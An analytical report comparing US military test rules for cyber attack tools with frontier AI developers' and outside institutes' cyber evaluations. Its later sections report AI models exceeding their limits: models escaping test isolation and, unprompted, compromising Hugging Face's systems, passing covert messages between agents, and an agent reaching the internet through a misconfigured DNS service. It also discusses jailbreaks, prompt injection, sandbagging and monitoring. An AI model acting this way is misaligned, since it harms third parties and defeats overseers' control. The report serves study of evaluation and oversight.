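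Commanders and AI evaluators both need to measure how detectable an attack is, although commanders want low detectability and an evaluator would see it as a reason for concern. The same is true of attribution, which the Department of War defines broadly enough to include plausible guesses about an attack's source and purpose. An AI agent might make its user harder to identify if many people's agents attack in similar ways, but the developer's account records might make identification easier. A test that ends when the model submits a flag doesn't measure either effect.

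If the port's server also runs a hospital's appointment system, the port tool could shut down both. A commander might reject the tool because of this collateral damage, but a criminal might not care. An AI model's poor control over side effects may therefore increase the harm from an attack without making the attack less likely. Capture-the-flag tasks rarely include other systems that could be damaged, but a cyber range could include bystander machines and record how many the model disrupts.

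An authorised attack is the proper use of a military cyber tool, though someone might misuse the tool by aiming it at the wrong network. Using a public AI model for a cyberattack is usually misuse, so developers test the model's safeguards, often separately from its ability to carry out attacks.

**Co-optability** is the potential for someone to take over or reuse a tool, or part of it, without authorisation. The port's technicians might find the program, copy it and send it back against an American port. Testers must also estimate how much effort this would take. For an AI model, the nearest equivalents are theft of the model, prompts that get around its safeguards, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. A defender could use prompt injection to turn an attacking agent against its operator. AI testers already study these weaknesses. The military's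 emphasis on effort would suit their work too, because a safeguard that takes an expert a month to defeat is much better than one that takes a beginner an hour.

Two other entries, training and usability, concern the tool's operators. Comparisons of people working with and without a model's help measure something similar.

### Hazard assessments and emergency waivers

Before finalising a test plan, testers must formally assess hazards and safety risks. They look for ways the tool could interact with critical infrastructure and with systems whose failure would be especially serious, including nuclear weapons, their command and control systems and the associated power systems. They use the findings to decide what the test must not touch.

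Suppose the port tool spreads through a software update server, and the range's copy of that server has a forgotten connection to the internet. The testers might cut the connection, disable the spreading function in early runs, or rule out some targets. The assessment can also change which of the 26 considerations apply. The testers must give a detailed written reason for dropping any consideration and explain any they can't test adequately.

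Failures in AI evaluations can also have effects outside the test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) cites failures involving cyber capabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluation programs, which the companies disclosed in July 2026. An AI agent needs a broader hazard assessment than a conventional tool does. Apart from bugs, the port tool does what its programmers specified, whereas an agent chooses its own steps, so testers have to consider everything its tools and network access would allow.

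In an emergency, a combatant commander can waive some of the test considerations, but never all of them. If the operation would take place under Cyber Command's authority, the commander has to ask Cyber Command for permission. The request must include a legal review and explain why the operation is urgent, what the risk is, what testing the developer has already done and how long the waiver should last.

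The Department of War treats a testing waiver mainly as a postponement. The organisation responsible for the tool must still complete the skipped tests, and its annual report must cover any unintended consequences. The rule is sensible, but its obvious weakness is that a commander may request a waiver of unlimited length. Cyber Command decides how long a waiver to grant.

Even without a waiver, commanders can approve changes to testing to fit the pace of operations, and services can adjust it to fit available resources. These routine changes could reduce testing more than emergency waivers do. A commander who accepts the risk of an undertested tool at least needs it to work, but when an AI developer releases a model early, much of the risk from its cyber ability falls on people who had no part in the decision.

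### Does a general-purpose model count as an attack tool?

The instruction covers any compiled or scripted code that uses decision logic to cause an attack effect, and it explicitly includes AI and machine learning logic. It excludes "unmodified, publicly available software, firmware, and hardware". It is unclear whether the instruction covers a general-purpose model like the one behind a public chatbot. The interpretation that follows is based on the text and is not a ruling by the department.

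The question matters in practice. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini on its AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Two days later, DiMolfetta described a planned Pentagon cyber strategy that emphasises both offensive operations and AI (*Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, 2026).

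The easiest case to classify is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If a military office uses one unchanged to summarise reports, the instruction does not cover it. The model is still public software, and to meet the instruction's definition of a covered tool, it must have been developed for military cyber operations, which it was not.

Suppose a cyber team gives the same model a scaffold that lets it scan the port's network, choose a weakness and exploit it. The team hasn't changed the model, but it has written code that uses the model's decisions to cause an attack effect. The test rules should therefore cover the whole agent. Otherwise a team could avoid them by building every attack tool around a public model. The test should include the model as well as the scaffold, because the model makes the decisions and the instruction extends to every enabling capability in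 the end-to-end mission.

If the team trains the model further on attack data, the model counts as modified. Whether it is also an attack tool depends partly on its intended use, because the same training could help a defender find weaknesses.

Models that run on a company's servers are harder to classify. The public can use ChatGPT but can't obtain the software, so whether it counts as "publicly available software" is debatable. The company can also change the model while the military's scaffold stays the same. If the company offers a version with weaker safeguards only to approved customers, that version seems to fall outside the exclusion, because it isn't publicly available in the ordinary sense.

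The instruction also excludes "tactics, techniques, and procedures". If an operator asks a chatbot how to get past the port's firewall and then types the commands by hand, the instruction probably doesn't cover the advice. It does seem to cover a script the chatbot writes to select which of the port's services to shut down. An agent could write dozens of these scripts during one operation, and nobody could test each of them first. Testing how the agent writes and uses scripts within fixed limits would make more sense, but the instruction has no explicit rule about this.

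On this reading, the instruction doesn't require the military to test a public model's attack ability until someone builds the model into an attack tool. That works when the military controls who builds the tool, but it wouldn't work for an AI developer, because strangers can write a scaffold on the day of release. A developer has to test the model before knowing which tool it will become part of, and will usually have to build its own scaffold to do so.

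### What the military's AI guidance adds

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI-enabled systems in general. It starts from the position that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can change the result, and developers update them quickly. Testers therefore can't easily generalise from a few tests to everything the system might do. Its recommendations include involving testers from the start and using mathematical proofs alongside physical tests.

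The most useful idea for AI cyber tests is in the Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems. It separates four sets of data:

- Developers train the model on the first set.
- They use a second set to check its progress and adjust its settings.
- Developers and testers share a third set, which they use to assess the finished model.
- Testers keep a fourth set from the developers. It has no examples in common with the others, represents operational conditions and includes unfamiliar cases.

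The last set would help keep the answers out of a model's training data. For a cyber evaluation, it could consist of private networks with flaws the developer has never seen. Under the manual, testers should also keep adding to the set.

However, the manual as issued doesn't apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The 2025 guidebook leaves generative AI to later editions. An attack agent built on a language model would therefore fall under Instruction 3600.03 but outside the most relevant AI manual. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) may help with agents that choose their own steps. The restricted guidebook on offensive tools may also have suitable methods, but the instruction cites an edition from August 2024.

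Program offices can have trouble using the guidance that does exist. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) followed an invented AI program and a conventional software program through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The official guidance handled general cybersecurity well but was weaker on tracing a model's training data, deciding when to retrain it and dealing with a decline in its performance. Much of the AI advice was in supplementary documents, so each office had to work out how to apply it. Lugo and Davis recommend a dedicated AI branch within the existing process.

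Time and staff are also short. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2026, notes that the Pentagon's January strategy prioritises speed and that the office overseeing responsible AI use has workforce and collaboration problems. The Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI in February. Automation may help somewhat. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, the Pentagon wants software that can run agentic and adversarial tests and continuously monitor a model's performance.

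### Proposals to test AI in stages

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) proposes developmental tests in controlled environments, followed by operational tests that move gradually from low-stakes to higher-stakes settings. Under this approach, an attack agent could start on a closed range, then face an active defender there, and then move to a military exercise on a network whose owner has agreed to take part.

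The order is sensible, but it assumes that success at one stage is evidence about the next, which is often doubtful for AI agents. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices and identified eight underlying assumptions that are less reliable for agents. These fall into four groups: that testers can describe what the system might do, rely on it to stay the same, predict how its parts will behave together, and count on people to supervise it. For example, an agent that remembers earlier sessions may act differently next week even if nobody has updated it.

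Richard and colleagues studied military command and control, where agents would help commanders plan and make decisions, but these problems also apply to attack agents. They conclude that current methods can't support a broad claim that such a system works safely, though more mature methods could support narrower claims. For the port agent, a narrow claim might be that it stopped the scheduling software in 18 of 20 trials on a specified type of network with a specified set of tools. A separate program could block all traffic to addresses outside an approved list, so that safety wouldn't depend on the agent following its instructions. Richard and colleagues also suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires.

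Staged testing also depends on being able to stop between stages. The military can keep an attack agent on the range until it is satisfied. A company that runs a model on its own servers can start with a few customers and withdraw access if something goes wrong. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so any staged testing has to happen before publication.

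## Developers' internal cyber tests as developmental testing

An AI developer doesn't know who will use its model for attacks, or with what tools, so it first works out who might misuse the model and how much help from it would be unacceptable.

### Setting a threshold

The first step is a threat model, an account of who might attack what, and how. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists the usual parts. Suppose a developer is worried that a criminal gang will try to shut down a port and demand a ransom. The developer breaks the attack into a kill chain, as the military's testers do in phase 2, and writes down its assumptions about the gang's skills and the port's defences. Then it looks for the bottleneck, the step the gang would struggle with most. If the gang can buy stolen passwords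 but can't write code to exploit the port's server, the developer should test how well the model writes exploits.

In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes bottlenecks in terms of cost. Its staff studied several high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and asked how far AI could reduce it. If step $i$ costs $c_i$ and the model cuts that cost by a fraction $r_i$, the whole attack costs

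$$\sum_i (1-r_i)\,c_i.$$

In an invented example, the gang would spend 10,000 dollars on finding a target, 70,000 on writing the exploit and 20,000 on everything else. A model that makes finding targets 90 percent cheaper lowers the total from 100,000 dollars to 91,000. One that makes exploit writing 90 percent cheaper lowers it to 37,000. An average score across both skills would not show this difference. The formula also leaves out a gang that couldn't have written the exploit at any price. For that gang, the model makes the attack possible rather than cheaper.

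Most developers then set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers more testing or stronger safeguards. They could instead base the threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure but a poor guide to danger. The probability of harm would be more relevant, but nobody can estimate it reliably. The Forum suggests using computing power to decide which models to examine, then comparing each with a reference model.

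Cyber thresholds mostly concern models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or models that carry out whole attacks alone. The table paraphrases thresholds the Forum collected in February 2026 and the one OpenAI restated in August.

| Developer | A model crosses the threshold if it can | Words that need interpreting |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled attacker material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | "Material" |
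| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | "Significantly" |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | "Severe" |
| Meta (first of three) | Break into a well-protected company network from start to finish, automatically | "Best practice" |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | "Many", "hardened" |

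Meta's threshold is the easiest to test. Meta's staff can build a company network with every update installed and two-step login, and see whether the model gets in. The other thresholds are harder to apply, because the Army could check the Manpack's reliability against a required number of hours, but there is no such number for "significantly". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgment here, which makes it hard to compare companies' decisions. It also points out that the thresholds barely cover highly skilled attackers, who may need less help but could do the most damage.

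Google DeepMind also has an alert threshold below the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber ability but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. An early warning is useful because a model can improve a lot between tests.

### Running the tests

Developers can test any checkpoint they save. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes "snapshots" taken during training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the general public as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos, with looser ones.

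Most of the published results are for the final snapshots. Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the model can do and Fable to learn what an ordinary user would experience. This distinction is not exact, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones, and the model still refuses some malicious requests because of its training. The helpful-only version avoids this problem.

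The tasks have to match the threat model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses capture-the-flag tasks to study how a model could help human attackers, because each task isolates one skill. It tests autonomous attacks by having the model attempt complete attacks in 32 test environments. Complete attacks are a reasonable test of autonomy, but capture-the-flag tasks are weaker evidence about help for humans. A model that finds a flag alone clearly has the skill, but a beginner might not know what to ask for or how to use the answer.

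Elicitation is harder to get right when the developer uses models in unusually powerful ways. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. Testers would learn little about what a group that size could do from a cyber test with a single agent and a small token budget. Unlike a radio, a model might also do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging.

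Anthropic's cyber results for the 5.1 models cover three subjects:

- **Ability.** The four main tests are ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz (named after Google's program for finding bugs in open-source software) and Firefox 147 (a version of the web browser). Mythos 5.1 matched or beat its predecessor, Mythos 5, across Anthropic's internal tests. It did substantially better than Claude Opus 5, a less powerful model, on almost all the cyber tests in the card, including these four. Anthropic concluded that the 5.1 models had the strongest overall cyber ability of any it had released.
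- **Coverage of the safeguards**, meaning whether they block what they should and allow the rest. Fable 5.1 relies on classifiers, separate programs that check exchanges and block risky ones. They target the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that any user may now have the model look for flaws in source code. They block less harmless work by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic chose this wide margin because the model is more capable.
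- **Robustness of the safeguards**, meaning whether they hold when someone tries to get around them. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) of critical severity.

The ability results mostly compare one model with another, and Anthropic uses such comparisons to choose safeguards. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos 5 and gave it safeguards similar to those of the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8. This approach is quick, and it is sensible if the older models' safeguards were adequate, but it repeats any mistake made in choosing them.

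OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra against the Critical threshold directly. In August 2026, preliminary test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. After weeks of further testing, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. It released the model two days later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's scores as 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym.

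After a perfect score, ExploitBench can no longer measure improvement. Neither score is enough to determine whether a model is Critical, because the threshold concerns many hardened real-world systems and a benchmark is a limited set of prepared tasks, so somebody has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

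### How well the six questions fit

| Question | Developers' internal cyber tests | Do they resemble developmental testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | Mostly the developer's own staff | Yes |
| What is it for? | Measuring ability, choosing safeguards and finding faults in them | Partly |
| Which version? | Checkpoints, versions with fewer refusals, then the final model | Yes |
| Who operates it? | Usually a scaffold that specialists have set up | Yes |
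| In what environment? | Prepared tasks and isolated networks | Yes |
| Which decision does it serve? | Further training, staff use, release and the choice of safeguards | Partly |

Developers' internal cyber tests most resemble developmental testing in timing, access and repetition. Developers can start before the model is finished, test versions that no outsider will ever receive, and rerun the tests after each change. The tests also change. On September 22, after updating some of its alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), OpenAI (2026) added Astra's results on the new versions to its system card. Without that rerun, nobody could tell whether a later model scored differently because the model had changed or because the test had.

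The analogy fits release decisions less well. A major weapon program needs an operational test before full production, whereas an AI developer can release a model based mainly on its own developmental evidence, with outside tests as a supplement.

### When the test finds too much ability

The larger difference is in purpose. The Army could fix the Javelin's launch failures by redesigning a part, but a cyber test may reveal that a model works too well, which leaves the developer with no faulty part to replace. Anthropic said that it had not optimised Sonnet 5 for cyber tasks and that any cyber skill probably came from the model's general abilities. Removing that skill could therefore make the model worse at ordinary programming and at finding flaws for defenders to fix.

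Developers usually leave a model's cyber abilities in place and restrict their use. Fable 5, released in June 2026, had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI released Astra with exploit writing blocked and at first offered the model's advanced cyber abilities only to a group of testers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* combines its cyber levels with deployment limits and security measures.

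The ability test is therefore closer to the threat assessment in phase 1 of the military's guidebook than to a test of the radio. Engineers use it to learn how strong the safeguards have to be. The safeguards are the equipment they are building, and testing them is developmental testing in the ordinary sense. The engineers find harmful requests that the classifiers miss and harmless work that they block, adjust the classifiers, and test again.

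A single combined test can't separate a model's capability from the strength of its safeguards. Let $a$ be the chance that the model completes an attack when nothing stops it, and $b$ the chance that the request gets past the safeguards. In the combined test, the attack succeeds with probability $ab$. Suppose one model has $a = 0.02$ and no safeguards, so $b = 1$, and another has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.025$. Both succeed 2 percent of the time. If somebody then publishes a jailbreak that always works, the second model's success rate rises to 80 percent, while the first's stays at 2 percent.

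The low value of $b$ also offers little protection against repeated attempts. If an attacker tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 2.5 percent chance of getting through, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one does. Closing the attacker's account early would prevent many of these attempts, but neither account closures nor classifiers would stop someone who stole a copy of the model.

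Separate testing carries a risk because measuring a model's full ability requires reducing its safeguards. In July 2026, during internal cyber tests, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to, attacked and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

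*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that a research model OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible. The model wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages, which let supposedly separate agents leave messages for each other, and it reached the internet through the same service. This resembles the forgotten connection in the port example, which a military hazard assessment is supposed to catch before the test starts. In a less serious case, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it.

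### What "shift left" means for a model

A military program tests early mainly because late repairs cost more. An AI developer has another reason to test early, because a capable model can do harm before release. Unlike a badly designed radio on a workbench, a model that can break into networks is dangerous as soon as it runs with tools, even if only the developer's staff can use it.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the lower threshold, High, the company must reduce the risks sufficiently before deployment. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. That rule only works if OpenAI tests models during training. If it first tested a model just before release, it could find that the stricter rule should have applied months earlier.

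OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run, before it had a final answer about Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, cites the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra.

The next point at which to test a model is when staff start using it. This can be well before customers get it, and employees' agents may have more access than customers' agents do. Companies have not agreed on how much testing should come before internal use. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), one company said it finished outside safety tests before broad internal use, another said it finished them afterwards, and a third said it did only some of them beforehand.

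### OpenAI's pause and its stage reviews

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent was working on a training task that involved searching for information. It was not allowed to use the internet, but it found a misconfigured DNS service (DNS translates website names into addresses) and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

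OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. More frequent cyber tests might not have caught the problem, because the agent was doing a search task and not a hacking test. Early testing therefore needs to include continuous monitoring of ordinary training as well as scheduled tests.

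On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI said it was working towards this goal.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. To move to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or decide against release.

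During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet count on a model to behave well. It trains frontier models without internet access, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so engineers can fix the weak points. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do, so the automatic stop may matter more in a case like September's.

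Before staff can use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether it gets around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests replay records of earlier work with Codex, the company's programming assistant. OpenAI also installs the same cyber misuse classifiers that the public version will have. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company regards moving the model out of isolation as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's messages and source code.

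Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks on the safeguards, and outside groups test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts from internal use. This makes staff use a kind of early operational test, with real users doing real work. However, these users are unrepresentative, because OpenAI's employees know the product well and few of them are trying to use it for crime.

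These reviews resemble the military's decision points, and they come early enough to change what the developer does. However, many of the tests run before staff use a model examine what it tends to do when nobody has asked for an attack, while the Critical threshold concerns what it could do for an attacker or on its own. The July incident involved both, since the models were skilled enough to break out and did so although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

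### Developers grading their own work

The company that profits from a release also writes the threshold, chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results. The National Research Council panel described similar incentives for weapon program managers. A developer can also change the standard itself. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August, just as Astra approached the top cyber level, the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Hugging Face incident gave it good reasons for a rewrite, but the timing shows how much power the company has over its own limits.

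Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's latest system card, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the decisions are usually good, but wants Anthropic to say which biology scores would have led to a different decision. The same request would be reasonable for cyber tests. If a company wrote down in advance which results would count as "significantly" enhancing an attack, it would have less room to reinterpret the results just before a release.

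Vague thresholds also matter more now that these frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. If a company's threshold is vague, its legal commitment can be vague too.

Developers can reply that nobody else has the necessary access or speed. Their staff can test a checkpoint the day it is produced, remove its refusals, and give it more computing power than an outside group could afford. They can also act immediately on what they find. An outside laboratory that received a copy a few weeks before release could not have helped on September 20. Companies also do not always reach the conclusion that suits them. OpenAI placed Astra in its most restrictive category, which required extra safeguards and limited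 what it could offer customers at first.

The reply strongly supports having developers run tests, but only weakly supports letting them be the only judges of the results. The military also depends heavily on contractors' tests, but it still gives the results to evaluators who don't answer to the program manager. Astra's Critical rating is some evidence of honesty, but a developer that missed a dangerous ability because of weak elicitation would look just as honest to outsiders.

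OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026. The groups work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This could give independent assessors much of the access that developers say outsiders lack. However, the pilot covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so OpenAI's own staff and the outside groups that test models before release still measure attack ability.

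## Outside testing before release

Outside groups test many of the most capable models in the weeks before release. These testers don't work for the developer, which is one reason to consider their tests the operational tests of AI. Whether they are depends on what the developer gives the testers and what the testers do with it.

### Access and agreements

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that has tracked the cyber ability of AI models since 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both rely on developers to share models voluntarily.

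OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give CAISI's predecessor access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, and that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements now have new terms that reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The companies provide versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

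The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) created a second arrangement in June. Federal agencies are to build a classified test of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer such a model for government testing for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of model releases.

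Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days. A short period is enough to run existing tests, since most are automated, but not to build a new network to attack or to have experts read long records of what the model did and work out why it failed. Outside testers therefore depend heavily on work they did before they got access to the model.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that California is still working out how to implement its law, and that its choices could affect AI policy well beyond the state. A duty to publish a safety framework does not in itself require a developer to let outsiders test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before release.

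### AISI's 32-step network attack

AISI's two main kinds of cyber test are a set of about 95 short tasks and a small number of cyber ranges. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, and the hardest normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience.

The best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

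OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI later reported that it had succeeded in three of ten. By July, four publicly released closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) had finished the range. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

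| Model | When the institutes reported it | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 2, later 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 |
| The strongest closed models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 |

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish the range, but too few to measure reliably how often it does. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). Ten attempts on the range therefore can't distinguish Mythos Preview's first checkpoint from GPT-5.5.

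The short tasks don't show whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview is more capable either. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the expert tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent, but AISI had earlier reported 73 percent for Mythos Preview. The change since 2025 is much clearer, because no model could complete any expert task before April 2025.

AISI concluded from the range that Mythos Preview can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody has given it access. The range has no active defender, so AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

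AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure to finish the range is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

### Why the version matters

After publishing these results, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. Only weeks earlier, AISI had said in its report on GPT-5.5 that no model had finished "Cooling Tower".

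The improvement on "The Last Ones" could partly be luck. The two checkpoints finished nine of 20 attempts between them. If they were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of those nine successes by chance about 18 percent of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change its estimates significantly.

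The military's rules on data pedigree are meant to handle this problem. An outside test of an AI model should likewise record the exact checkpoint, scaffold and safeguards. If the developer keeps training the model after the test, somebody should rerun at least part of the test on the version customers will get. At the prices in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one full attempt at the range with Claude Opus 4.5 costs about $85, so ten would cost about $850. Staff time is the larger expense, and the developer also has to provide the final version early enough for the rerun.

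Changes to safeguards cause the same difficulty. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch. The test helped OpenAI find a fault, which is the purpose of a developmental test, but it didn't provide independent evidence that the repair worked.

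Results also become outdated quickly because newer models are so much better. For its short tasks, AISI estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits properly. A government institute has to keep building harder tests to remain useful, and the developer of a new model is usually the first to learn that existing tests have become too easy.

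### Private evaluators and real software

Developers also hire or work with private laboratories. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. Its main test, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model gets a goal, such as running its own code on a database server, and has to find a way to achieve it. This is more realistic than a range whose designers have made sure that a route exists.

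Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and a modern phone. The browser attack was incomplete because Irregular had switched off a protective layer that ordinary users have. On a separate set of short tasks, Astra was better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but scored almost the same on evasion (52 percent to Sol's 51), which an average across all the tasks would have hidden.

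Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions weren't very good. Sol solved 14 percent of the easy challenges, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven "elite" challenges, but with so few, a model with a one in three chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 6 percent of the time.

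Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own experts did. They gave Astra the source code of a browser and of a kernel (the core of an operating system), ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and didn't let anyone suggest ideas to it. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the protective layers of a browser version that turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also took control of the hardened kernel within 12 hours.

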